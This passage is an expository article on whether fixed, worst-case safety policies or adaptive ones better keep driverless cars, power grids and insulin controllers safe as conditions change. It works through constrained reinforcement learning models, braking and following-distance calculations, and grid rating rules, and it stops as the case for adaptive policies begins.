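# Fixed safety policies under changing traffic, grid load and human behaviour

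## How changing conditions make a fixed policy unsafe

Many automated systems follow a fixed policy. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and it is fixed if engineers write or train it once, test it, and then leave it unchanged while the system is in service. Driverless cars brake, grid relays disconnect customers, and insulin pumps set doses according to such policies. A system with a fixed policy can still react to events. For example, a car that brakes for a pedestrian and cruises along an empty road follows the same policy in both cases.

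A test of a fixed policy covers only the conditions in which it was run. If a car stops in time on every dry day of a trial, the result holds for dry days, but the same software can still crash the car into a barrier on the first wet day. Much of the research on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, but hand-written rules have the same problem.

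### Three settings

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use three settings to explain why their mathematics matters: collision avoidance in changing traffic, emergency control of a power grid under changing load, and automated medical care for people whose behaviour changes. They warn that a medical system that does not adapt "could quickly violate the safety constraint and incur a severe loss". The settings serve only as motivation. The paper proves theorems about an algorithm and reports no measurements from cars, grids or hospitals. The choice of examples was also fairly loose, since their 2023 preprint, *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, mentions weather and traffic rules and leaves out the grid.

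On the road, the policy turns what the car's sensors detect into steering, braking and acceleration. The safety constraint, or the limit the system must respect, is that the car does not collide. In practice, the car must also keep a minimum gap and obey traffic law. Traffic varies in its density, its speed and how aggressively other drivers merge. The weather also varies, which changes the effect of pressing the brake.

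On the grid, the policy deals with contingencies, which are sudden losses of a component such as a line, a generator or a large load. The usual practice, according to *Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (2024), is to draw up control strategies in advance. One common strategy is under-voltage load shedding, in which a relay disconnects a block of customers when the voltage at a substation stays below a set level for a set time. This is meant to stop the disturbance from spreading. The constraint is that voltage must return to its permitted range after a fault, reaching set levels by set times. But the load changes, and a block of customers large enough to restore the voltage on a mild evening may be too small on a hot afternoon, when many air conditioners are running. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) make this criticism of existing schemes in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control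 via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, though they are also proposing a learned replacement.

The best-studied clinical case is type 1 diabetes, where a controller sets the patient's insulin dose. Too much insulin drives blood glucose dangerously low, so the safety constraint is a minimum glucose level. The patient's body weight, diet and sensitivity to insulin all drift, and *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) concludes that the controller's parameters need regular readjustment. Its experiment uses a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and switches the simulated patient's body parameters back and forth between two known configurations. Real patients do not alternate between two known configurations, so the experiment can show how a controller performs under drift but not how much drift to expect.

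### Policy, constraint and stationary environment

The standard model for all three settings is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In Ding and Lavaei's version, one run of the system is an episode of H steps. At each step the system is in some state. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in that state, and the environment then moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the present state and the action. Two numbers between 0 and 1 come with every step. The reward r measures how well the task is going, and the utility g serves here as a safety score. Adding up the safety scores of an episode and averaging over chance gives

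V_g = the expected value of g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H,

which lies somewhere between 0 and H. The CMDP then asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy V_g ≥ b, where b is the required threshold. The safety margin of a policy is the difference V_g − b. Many papers flip the sign and require an expected cost to stay below a ceiling, which comes to the same thing.

Suppose each trip is an episode of 100 steps, g is 1 whenever the car keeps a safe gap and 0 otherwise, and b is 99. A policy that loses the gap for one step on every trip meets the constraint. So does a policy that drives 99 trips perfectly and is unsafe throughout the hundredth, because the constraint applies only to the average. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stricter forms. A hard constraint must hold at every step, a chance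 constraint limits the probability of a violation, and a tail-risk criterion limits the average severity of the worst outcomes. Collision avoidance needs a stronger constraint than an average, but most of the theory uses averages because they are easier to optimise and to prove things about.

All of this normally assumes that the environment is stationary, which Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, define as a decision in a given state always having the same distribution of consequences. Events can still vary by chance in a stationary environment, as when cars come and go or patients eat and sleep, but the probabilities behind them stay the same. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, drop this assumption and let the transition probabilities, rewards,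 safety costs and thresholds all differ from one period to the next. They also review the field and find that safe reinforcement learning methods generally treat the environment as fixed.

Whether an environment counts as stationary depends partly on how it is described. If a car's list of states leaves out friction, rain changes how the car responds to the same action in what it treats as the same state. If the car measures friction and uses it as an input, rain is just another state, and one fixed policy can drive gently on wet roads and faster on dry ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, describes a family of models in which non-stationarity comes from the system's incomplete view of the world rather than from the world itself. This suggests that designers can fix the problem by adding inputs, but that works only for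 conditions they thought of, can measure, and had enough data on to choose the right action. The failures below come from conditions that fell short of at least one of these requirements.

### Four routes to failure

When there is water on a road, the same brake pressure at the same speed and distance from an obstacle has a different result. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) describes an extreme case from April 2026, in which an empty Waymo driverless taxi drove into standing water in San Antonio and the flood carried it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software could let a car slow down and then drive on into the water on higher-speed roads. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle but not enough for a flood. SFist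 guesses that the behaviour was an over-correction, since some earlier Waymo cars had stopped in traffic because of small puddles.

Those cars were arguably unsafe from the start, with the storm only exposing the problem, and the recall does call the behaviour a software defect. The model also allows the description that the storm made them unsafe, because V_g depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities. A claim that a policy is safe is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions. In practice, what matters is whether anyone had declared floods to be inside or outside the conditions for which the car was fit. An operational design domain is meant to specify this.

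Near a school, the safety constraint changes with the time of day. A car passing the gates at 50 km/h may be within the speed limit at seven in the morning but over it at eight, even though its grip and the road are the same. The transition probabilities can stay the same while the safety score g or the threshold b changes. A fixed policy can handle this if its inputs include the hour and the sign and its designers provided for them. Road works change the constraint on a freeway lane in the same way, but with less notice. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall of all 4,488 of the company's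 vehicles, again over closed freeway lanes and also because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. No map can contain a hand signal, because the officer creates that constraint on the spot. Research on safe learning has mostly paid little attention to such cases. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* identifies the assumption that constraints remain valid after deployment as a key limitation of existing methods.

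Dense traffic can make a policy unsafe even when the physics and the law stay the same. Suppose a car handles a sudden cut-in correctly 999 times out of 1,000, in any traffic. On quiet roads it meets one cut-in every ten trips, so it fails once in 10,000 trips. On crowded roads it meets ten cut-ins per trip and fails once in 100 trips. A track test of how well the car handles a cut-in would show the same 99.9% success rate in both cases. Tomashevskiy's survey distinguishes covariate shift, a change in how often the inputs occur, from concept drift, a change in what follows from a given input, as on the wet road. Anyone looking for the fault has to count how often each situation occurs, because tests of one situation at a time don't detect covariate shift.

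A fixed policy can also become unsafe when many units rely on the same backup. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff to confirm what they should do, which is called remote assistance. In December 2025, power failures in San Francisco put out traffic signals over a wide area. According to Waymo's explanation, as reported by SFist, many cars sought confirmation at dark intersections at the same time, the staff could not keep up, and robotaxis stood in traffic and added to the gridlock. A blackout can abruptly overload a backup that is normally adequate. Suppose 1,000 cars each call for help once every two hours, and each call takes 30 seconds of staff time. Five people can handle 600 calls an hour, which is enough for the 500 they receive. If a blackout then brings each car to a dark intersection every six minutes, and it calls each time, the staff receive 10,000 calls an hour. The same five people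 can answer only 6% of them, and the operator would need more than 80 people to answer them all.

No single car in that example does anything wrong, and a trial of one car in a blackout would go well because the staff would answer at once. For a single car, the overload looks like a change in dynamics, because requests for help that used to be answered in seconds now bring a long wait. But the overload is partly caused by the other cars running the same policy. Researchers call non-stationarity passive when it comes from outside the system and active when the system's own actions produce it, and the San Francisco case combines the two. The case also breaks an assumption behind some of the available guarantees. Chandak and colleagues, for instance, limit their method to changes that the system's past actions do not influence.

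### A braking rule on a wet road

The wet road is simple enough to work through in numbers. A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a level road. Its rule is to brake fully when a stationary obstacle is 50 m ahead. If the brakes act at once and the tyres use all the available grip, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2 × μ × 9.81),

where v is the speed and μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. With μ = 0.7, a plausible figure for dry asphalt, the car stops in 45.5 m and has 4.5 m to spare. With μ = 0.4 it would need almost 80 m. It reaches the obstacle still moving at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

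The rule fails once friction drops below about 0.64, only 9% below the dry-road figure, because the stopping distance then exceeds 50 m. Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in friction, so it rises steeply just past that point. At μ = 0.60, the car hits at 6 m/s.

The sensors, brakes and software all work as designed, and there are no collisions at μ = 0.7 or μ = 0.65. But the gap in front of the stopped car shrinks from 4.5 m to about 1 m before the first collision, so engineers who log it can detect a danger that crash counts don't show.

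### How much safety a fixed policy can lose

The braking rule requires monitoring only one number, but most policies face changes that affect many states slightly, so a general bound is useful for them. Suppose the same policy runs in an old and a new version of the environment, with safety scores between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in every state, the single-step score differs between the versions by at most ε_g, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_P in L1 distance. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next states. If half a percentage point of probability moves from "car holds its lane" to "car skids", one probability falls by 0.005 and the other rises by 0.005, so the L1 distance is 0.01.

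The bound follows by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step only the score itself can differ, so the gap between the two versions is at most ε_g. At an earlier step, with k steps still to come, the remaining score lies between 0 and k. The worst that the new probabilities can do is to move a share ε_P/2 from a next state worth k to a next state worth 0, at a cost of kε_P/2. Each step therefore adds at most ε_g + kε_P/2 to the gap, where k runs from H − 1 down to 0. The numbers from 0 to H − 1 add up to H(H − 1)/2, which gives

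change in V_g ≤ Hε_g + H(H − 1)ε_P/4.

Lobel and Parr (2024) derive this inequality in an appendix to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They use it to bound how much a value computed in an imperfect model can differ from the true one. The algebra needs only two environments and one policy, so the inequality also holds with old conditions in place of the model and new conditions in place of reality.

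A small change in how the world responds is far more dangerous in the long run than an equally small change in how each step scores. Over 100 steps, a shift of 0.01 in the scores alone lowers the total score by at most 1 point out of 100. A shift of 0.01 in the transition probabilities alone can lower it by up to 24.75 points, because reaching a worse state early can reduce the score at every later step.

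Lobel and Parr also show that the inequality overstates the loss in long episodes, because it keeps adding error for probability that has already been misplaced. With ε_g = 0, the largest possible loss is H − (2/ε_P)(1 − (1 − ε_P/2)^H). For ε_P = 0.01, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Steps H (also the highest possible score) | Bound H(H − 1)ε_P/4 | Largest loss that can occur |
|---|---|---|
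| 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 24.75 | 21.2 |
| 1,000 | 2,498 (more than the whole score) | 801 |

In one environment that produces the largest loss, the system is safe at every step before the change and scores 100 out of 100. After the change, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of failing permanently, after which it scores 0 until the episode ends. The expected score falls by about 21 points, to about 79, and about 39% of episodes end in failure. If the policy had to score at least 90, it would go from 10 points above the requirement to about 11 below it.

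Most of the expected loss comes from failure being permanent. If the system had the same 0.5% chance of failure but recovered after one step, the expected loss over 100 steps would be about half a point. The bound is therefore a fair guide for collisions, blackouts and deaths, but it greatly overstates the loss when a car briefly gets too close to the one ahead and then restores the gap.

A policy with a known margin stays safe if the right-hand side of the inequality does not exceed that margin. With a margin of 5 points over 100 steps, the policy stays safe if the transition probabilities shift by up to 0.002, which means a tenth of a percentage point moves from good outcomes to bad at each step. Other drivers' behaviour would be hard to measure that precisely. The remaining causes of failure are a higher threshold and a different mix of starting situations. If the threshold b rises, the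 margin shrinks by the same amount. If the mix of starting situations changes by ε₀ in L1 distance, the loss can grow by up to Hε₀/2.

How much a worst-case bound matters in practice is open to dispute. Chandak and colleagues prove a similar result for endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, and construct an example that meets the bound exactly. They point out that unless the permitted change is so small that the problem is nearly stationary, the bound allows large swings in performance from one episode to the next. They then set the bound aside, arguing that performance changes smoothly in many real problems, such as when a treatment's effect on a patient shifts gradually or a robot's motors wear. They exclude sudden breaks such as physical damage to a robot. The smoothness assumption fits a patient's slow drift well, but it does not fit a cloudburst or a blackout.

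Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, makes a milder assumption, that risk does not jump when conditions shift slightly. The probability of a violation is then at most its old value plus a constant times the size of the change. The braking rule strains this assumption too, because it never leads to a collision at a friction of 0.65 and always does at 0.63. If friction varied from patch to patch, the risk would rise gradually instead of jumping, but still so steeply that the constant would have to be large.

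Theorists often describe change by a variation budget, the total amount by which the environment may change over a period. In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) compute it by adding up the largest shifts in reward, safety score and transition probabilities over every step and episode. A shift of 0.01 in the transitions at each of 100 steps adds up to a budget of 1. That much change can happen overnight or in small daily amounts over a hundred days. If the daily changes all go in the same direction, a fixed policy can lose up to 21 points in either case, but people have a hundred days to notice the gradual change.

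### Why the failure can come quickly

Ding and Lavaei do not specify how many hours or days "quickly" means. A natural yardstick is the time people need to notice the change and act on it. Suppose the constraint allows one violation per 10,000 trips, and traffic thickens, as in the cut-in example, until the true rate is one per 100. After 100 trips, there is still a 37% chance that no violation has occurred. After 300 trips, the chance of having seen at least one reaches 95%, but the expected number of violations is then three, where the constraint allowed 0.03.

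A single violation is also ambiguous. Even at the permitted rate, about 3% of runs of 300 trips contain one, so an operator watching many cities or vehicle types will see some of these runs by chance. An operator who waits for a second violation needs about 470 trips to be 95% sure of seeing it, and should expect nearly five violations in that time. When violations are rare and serious, counting them reveals the problem only after the harm that the constraint was meant to prevent has occurred.

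Ordinary performance measures respond even more slowly. Three failures among the latest 300 trips lower the share of successful trips over the last 10,000 by 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart. This fits the claim in Tomashevskiy's paper on adjustment speed that a safe policy can turn unsafe before long-run performance declines significantly. The paper's own experiment gives the claim weaker support. It simulates a car merging onto a highway while the traffic switches among regimes that differ in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. A learning system without safeguards committed violations on 6.9% of steps in the first 1,000 steps after a switch, and on 7.0% between steps 3,000 and 5,000. If danger were concentrated right after a switch, the first figure should be clearly higher. But the traffic had an even chance of switching at every step, so each window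 contains hundreds of switches, and the paper acknowledges that its measures do not isolate recovery from a single one. The system also kept learning throughout, so it was not a fixed policy.

How long 300 trips or decisions take depends on the setting. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week. If all of them encountered the changed condition, 300 trips would take about six minutes, and each further hour before a repair would add about 3,000 trips and 30 violations. A storm over one city affects fewer trips, so its effect takes longer to show in the figures. For a patient whose controller makes one risky decision a day, 300 decisions take most of a year, and the first violation may put the patient in hospital.

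## The case for one policy built for the worst conditions

Worst-case design means choosing one policy that is safe under every condition in a stated range. The braking rule that failed on the wet road is easy to redesign this way. At a friction of 0.4, the car needed almost 80 m to stop from 25 m/s, so an engineer who wants to cover wet roads makes it brake 80 m before the obstacle in all weather. Covering ice, with a friction of 0.1, takes 319 m. Alternatively, the car can still brake 50 m before the obstacle if it never drives faster than about 36 km/h. All of these rules are fixed, and they work even if nobody notices that the weather has changed.

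### Why engineers want a rule that never changes

Much of the case for a fixed policy is about testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They estimate that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. They propose a rule, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, that is simple enough to prove safe mathematically. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, and it stays valid until the software or the assumptions change. A policy that revises itself is harder to prove safe, because its developers must show that every policy it could become is safe.

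A fixed policy also stays the same after testing, so it will respond to a given situation next year as it did in the test, and investigators can rerun it after an accident. It cannot learn unsafe behaviour from misleading data, as some adaptive controllers have. Brakes will still wear and traffic will still change, so someone designing for the worst case has to include those changes in the range of conditions from the start.

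The last advantage is that nobody has to diagnose the present conditions correctly. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does depend on a diagnosis. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and answers in text, classifies the road surface, and its answer sets the friction value in the car's safety calculation. After extra training, it labelled 99.4% of test images correctly, though real roads would probably be harder because the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. Even at that accuracy, 1,800 classifications an hour would include about ten wrong labels. Many of these errors would do no harm, but labelling snow as dry asphalt before a bend could put the car off the road.

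Even a correct label for a street's condition may not be precise enough. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a stop depends on the small patches of road the tyres touch, not on the street's average condition. One car can brake hard on a cleared tyre track while the car behind it, slightly to one side, slides on ice. A worst-case rule can be applied without knowing which car is on ice.

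### The robust decision problem

The constrained Markov decision process described earlier requires V_g ≥ b in one environment, with one set of transition probabilities P. The robust version replaces P with an uncertainty set U, which contains every model of the environment that the designer wants to cover. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, state the problem as follows:

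maximise over π: the minimum of V_r(π, P) over all P in U,

subject to: the minimum of V_g(π, P) over all P in U ≥ b.

Here V_r is the expected total reward. The designer solves the problem before the system enters service and does not change the policy afterward. The constraint holds however often or quickly the true environment changes, as long as it stays in U.

Ganguly and Ghosh build U around a nominal model, usually a simulator. For each state, action and step, U contains every next-state distribution within a radius ρ of the nominal one. One of their measures of distance is total variation, which is half the L1 distance, so a radius of 0.005 lets half a percentage point of probability move at each step. If the system can fail permanently, the worst model in U is the one in the earlier example, where the score over 100 steps falls to about 79, and no policy can guarantee more than that.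 If the requirement is 90, no policy can meet it unless the radius shrinks to about 0.002. Widening the set makes the policy more cautious, until no policy can meet the requirement.

The distance measure matters as much as the radius. Ganguly and Ghosh also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite whenever a model gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. If the simulator contains no floods, a set built on this measure contains none either, however large the radius, and the guarantee would not cover flooding in San Antonio.

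Most methods also assume a rectangular set, in which the worst case can vary independently across states, actions and steps. This lets them solve the problem by working backwards from the last step. For other sets the calculation is in general NP-hard, as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, which means nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. But rectangular sets include combinations that will hardly ever occur, such as ice on every bend with every other driver at their most aggressive, and the policy must be safe in those too. The same paper limits the highest cost at any moment instead of the total, as collision avoidance requires.

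A policy can also lose reward by guarding against two worst cases at once. In an example by Ganguly and Ghosh, chance first sends the system down one of two branches. One branch earns a point of reward and the other a point of safety, and the final action then earns a point of either kind. The policy must collect one safety point on average, even in the worst model. If it remembers which branch it took, it can always earn the missing point and finish with one of each. If it sees only its current state, it must choose the safe action often enough to meet the safety requirement in the model that yields the fewest safety points. Its guaranteed reward is set by the opposite model, even though the two models cannot both be true. At a radius of 0.1, it can guarantee a reward of only 0.9. A policy with a memory avoids this loss and can still be a fixed policy.

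Robust learning of this kind is still studied mainly in the laboratory, and the worst-case rules in actual use are much simpler. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing methods, lists one that trains on many randomised simulators and penalises actions when the simulators disagree about the outcome. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves that its method approaches the best safe policy, but only to within an error that depends on the diameter of the uncertainty set. Ganguly and Ghosh tested their algorithm on two small artificial problems, one of which was a river with six islands. In the other, its policy "mostly" satisfied the constraint. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find that robust methods with probabilistic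 guarantees have been little studied on the grid.

### The RSS following distance

The best-known worst-case rule for automated driving is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed as a mathematical version of a driver's legal duty of care. Its simplest part requires a car to keep a large enough gap to avoid a collision even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at b_max, and the follower takes t seconds to respond, accelerates at rate a during that time, and then brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking its designers guarantee.

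If the follower starts at speed v_r, it covers v_r × t + ½at² while it responds and reaches a speed of v_r + at. It then needs (v_r + at)²/(2b_min) to stop. The car ahead, starting at v_f, stops in v_f²/(2b_max). The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r × t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. When the gap shrinks to d, the follower must respond and then brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, provided that car neither brakes harder than b_max nor rolls backwards. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the rule thus turns a question about future safety into a condition that the car can check now.

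Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the follower takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The follower covers 12.9 m before it brakes and is then moving at 26.5 m/s. With a guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², it needs another 87.8 m to stop, while the car ahead stops in 39.1 m. The safe distance is therefore about 62 m. If the designers can guarantee only 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 91 m.

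The number of cars a lane can carry per hour is the 90,000 m that a car covers in that time, divided by the sum of the gap between cars and the 5 m length of each car.

| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Friction this requires | Following distance (m) | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.61 | 32 | 2,410 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 62 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 91 | 940 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 149 | 580 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 325 | 270 |

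These figures assume that every car keeps exactly the minimum gap at a steady speed. The two-second gap that many drivers learn is 50 m at this speed and allows about 1,640 vehicles an hour. RSS with a guarantee of 4 m/s² is a little stricter than that. But lowering the guarantee from 4 to 3 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by 30%, and lowering it enough to cover ice reduces capacity by 80%.

*ScenePilot* (2026) traces the caution of RSS to two assumptions, the response time and the low guaranteed braking. In the 62 m example, the response time accounts for 22.5 m and the difference in braking for the other 39 m. Those 39 m depend on letting each car take its worst braking value independently of the other, as in a rectangular set. If the cars share a surface and neither can brake harder than 4 m/s², the safe distance falls from 62 m to 22.5 m. The shorter distance is safe only if both cars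 have the same grip, and the example of the cleared tyre track shows how they might not.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the following distance cars would need if one distance had to cover all conditions. They kept the speed at 25 m/s and the response time at 0.5 s, and varied the braking of both cars. For a follower on ice behind a car that can stop almost instantly, the distance was 727 m. With good grip for both cars, it was about 40 m. A lane can carry roughly 120 vehicles per hour at the longer distance and almost 2,000 at the shorter one.

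RSS does not cover everything because, as the paper introducing it acknowledges, driving would be impossible if a car had to prepare for the most extreme behaviour of everyone around it. The paper calls for regulators to choose "reasonable" values for the braking limits and allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow. A car following the rule must then identify the road surface, so the rule loses part of the advantage of needing no diagnosis.

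### Lost components and hot days on the grid

Grid operators have long used a worst-case rule called the N-1 rule. It requires a grid with N components to keep its voltages and line loadings within limits after losing any one of them. The uncertainty set contains the intact grid and each version of it with one component missing. Su and colleagues note that most grid constraints must hold at every instant, so satisfying them on average across the set would not be enough.

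Suppose three lines, each able to carry 500 MW, connect a city to its power stations. Together they could carry 1,500 MW, but if one failed at that level, the other two would have to carry 750 MW each. The N-1 rule therefore limits the total to 1,000 MW, which leaves a third of the capacity unused on ordinary days. Preparing for the loss of any two lines would cut the limit to 500 MW. With ten such lines, the N-1 rule would leave only a tenth of the capacity unused.

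The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component, however likely that loss is. Checking only single losses keeps the number of cases manageable, because a grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses but almost 50 million possible pairs. Operators usually add a few combinations that have a common cause, such as two circuits on the same towers, and leave out the rest. After one loss, they need time to rearrange generation, often up to half an hour, before the grid can survive another. The cases they check do not include losses that follow more quickly, as when generators disconnected within seconds of each other in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

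The rule stays fixed, but operators repeat the calculation with new inputs throughout the day as the load changes. They therefore do not have to plan every hour for the highest load of the year.

The 500 MW limit is often a worst-case figure. Current heats a line, making it expand and sag towards the trees and roads below. Engineers calculate a static rating, a single limit for all weather, by assuming hot air, strong sun and very little wind. A weather-adjusted rating changes with actual or forecast conditions. An ambient-adjusted rating mainly uses air temperature, while a dynamic rating also uses wind, sunshine or measurements on the line.

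A line's heating grows with the square of the current, and its cooling grows roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between line and air. Ignoring the sun and any change in the wind, the highest safe current is therefore proportional to √(T_max − T_air), where T_max is the line's temperature limit. If that limit is 75 °C and the static rating assumes air at 40 °C, this rough estimate lets the line carry 25% more than its static rating at 20 °C and 46% more at 0 °C. Under the N-1 rule, the three lines to the city could deliver about 1,250 MW at 20 °C instead of 1,000 MW.

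At 45 °C, however, the line can carry 7% less than its static rating. An operator who followed the rule and loaded the line to that rating would overload it. In a warming climate, this is an argument against static ratings that is separate from cost.

US regulators have moved away from static ratings. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order No. 881, issued in December 2021, required transmission providers to use ambient-adjusted ratings for service up to ten days ahead, with compliance due in July 2025. An ambient-adjusted rating is still a fixed policy, because air temperature is an input to a formula that doesn't change. Engineers still have to assume unfavourable values for anything the formula leaves out, usually the wind. The ratings also introduce a new weakness, since a forecast temperature that is too low produces a rating that is too high.

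### Ordinary days, excessive caution and the edge of the range

The most common objection to worst-case design is that it is too cautious on ordinary days. Koopman and colleagues doubt that other road users would tolerate a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day because the policy is built for icy hills. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air-taxi routes, similarly notes that the rule assures safety but does not guarantee any particular traffic flow. Bui, Das and colleagues write in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) that robust optimisation and similar methods worked well while power systems were fairly predictable. They expect these methods to struggle with the variability of wind and solar power, though they are arguing for learned controllers.

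Defenders can reply that designers can preserve the road's capacity by lowering speeds, although trips then take longer. With a guaranteed braking of 3 m/s², a lane carries 940 vehicles an hour at 90 km/h. If all the cars slow to 36 km/h, the safe distance falls from 91 m to 21 m and the lane carries about 1,380, slightly more than at 90 km/h with the stronger guarantee. Whether the longer trips are acceptable depends on how often conditions are bad enough to justify them, and few customers would want a rule that applied the lower speed every day.

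Another reply is that better data can shrink the uncertainty set. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies shields, which are filters that block actions likely to break a safety requirement. With few samples, robust shields stayed well above the required safety level but earned less reward, while shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell below that level. This is good evidence that the extra caution was necessary. As samples accumulated, the uncertainty sets shrank and the robust shields earned almost as much reward as a shield with perfect knowledge would. But the data came from an environment that stayed the same. If conditions shift, a set fitted closely to last year's traffic may exclude this year's, and the designer will have saved money by removing the protection that a worst-case policy was supposed to provide. *SafeCast* (2025),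 which predicts the movements of other vehicles, has a similar weakness as a model for worst-case rules. It infers their braking limits from their past trajectories to reduce over-caution, but vehicles may be able to brake harder than they did in the recorded data.

A second objection is that too much caution can be dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, though they give no data. Large gaps invite other cars to move in. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of a 62 m gap, the follower is left with 28.5 m. To restore the full distance, it might drive 2 m/s slower than the new car for about 17 seconds, and everyone behind it must slow down as well. Caution also shifted risk to other people when Waymo cars stopped in traffic because of small puddles. The danger is even clearer in medicine, where an insulin controller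 that avoids every possible low in blood glucose will give too little insulin and leave the patient with damaging highs.

The reply is that the designer left out some constraints in these cases. If blocking traffic or high glucose is dangerous, the designer should add a limit on it and look for a policy that satisfies both limits in every model. This is right in principle, but each added constraint makes it more likely that no policy qualifies. Koopman and colleagues give the example of capping how hard cars can brake. A cap would let the cars behind follow more closely, but one that was too strict would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes.

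The most important objection under changing conditions is that a fixed policy's safety guarantee covers only the conditions it was designed for. Yang and colleagues show how abruptly safety can decline outside them. In their simulation, a controller with safety limits frozen at dry-road values followed a car that braked hard to a stop. It succeeded in all 18 runs on a dry road, 17 of 18 on a wet road at night, and only 9 of 18 on snow. A version that adjusted its limits to the road and the visibility succeeded every time. The experiment does not show that worst-case design fails, because it did not test a controller with limits frozen at snow values. Such a controller would probably have stayed in its lane on snow but taken bends very slowly on dry roads.

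A policy can also be very cautious about one danger and still have no margin against another. On snow, the controller with frozen limits rarely came too close to the car ahead, but it left the lane because it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed. Another controller kept about twice its gap in clear weather and still failed in half of its snow runs because it took bends too fast.

Koopman and colleagues list other conditions outside the set, including a sudden freeze, a boulder that stops the car ahead, and a car that slides backwards down an icy hill. A policy can cover some of these by requiring a longer gap, which grows from 62 m to 101 m if the car ahead may stop dead. The set can also leave out a case by accident. The proof of the RSS formula assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. If the follower instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 3 m/s²,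 the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because it compares only the places where the cars stop. With the other values unchanged, the cars would collide before stopping unless they started at least 1.65 m apart. Koopman and colleagues found this omission and extended the formula to cover it.

Defenders of worst-case design answer that every guarantee has limits, and that theirs are at least written down where a regulator can inspect them. They can also add a fallback for conditions outside those limits. Koopman and colleagues propose defensive modes in which a car that leaves its permitted range usually stops. They also divide the range into smaller parts, each with its own worst case, so that the icy hill no longer determines the gap between cars on a dry motorway. Both measures require the car to recognise which conditions it is in. A worst-case policy does not need to do this while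 conditions stay within its range, but it can switch to a fallback only if something detects that they have left it.

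## The case for policies that adapt in use

An adaptive policy changes during use in response to recent data or forecasts. Its supporters argue that no practical safety margin can cover everything that might change over ten or twenty years, which they see as the weakness of worst-case design. They conclude that a policy must adapt if conditions will change by more than such a margin can cover.

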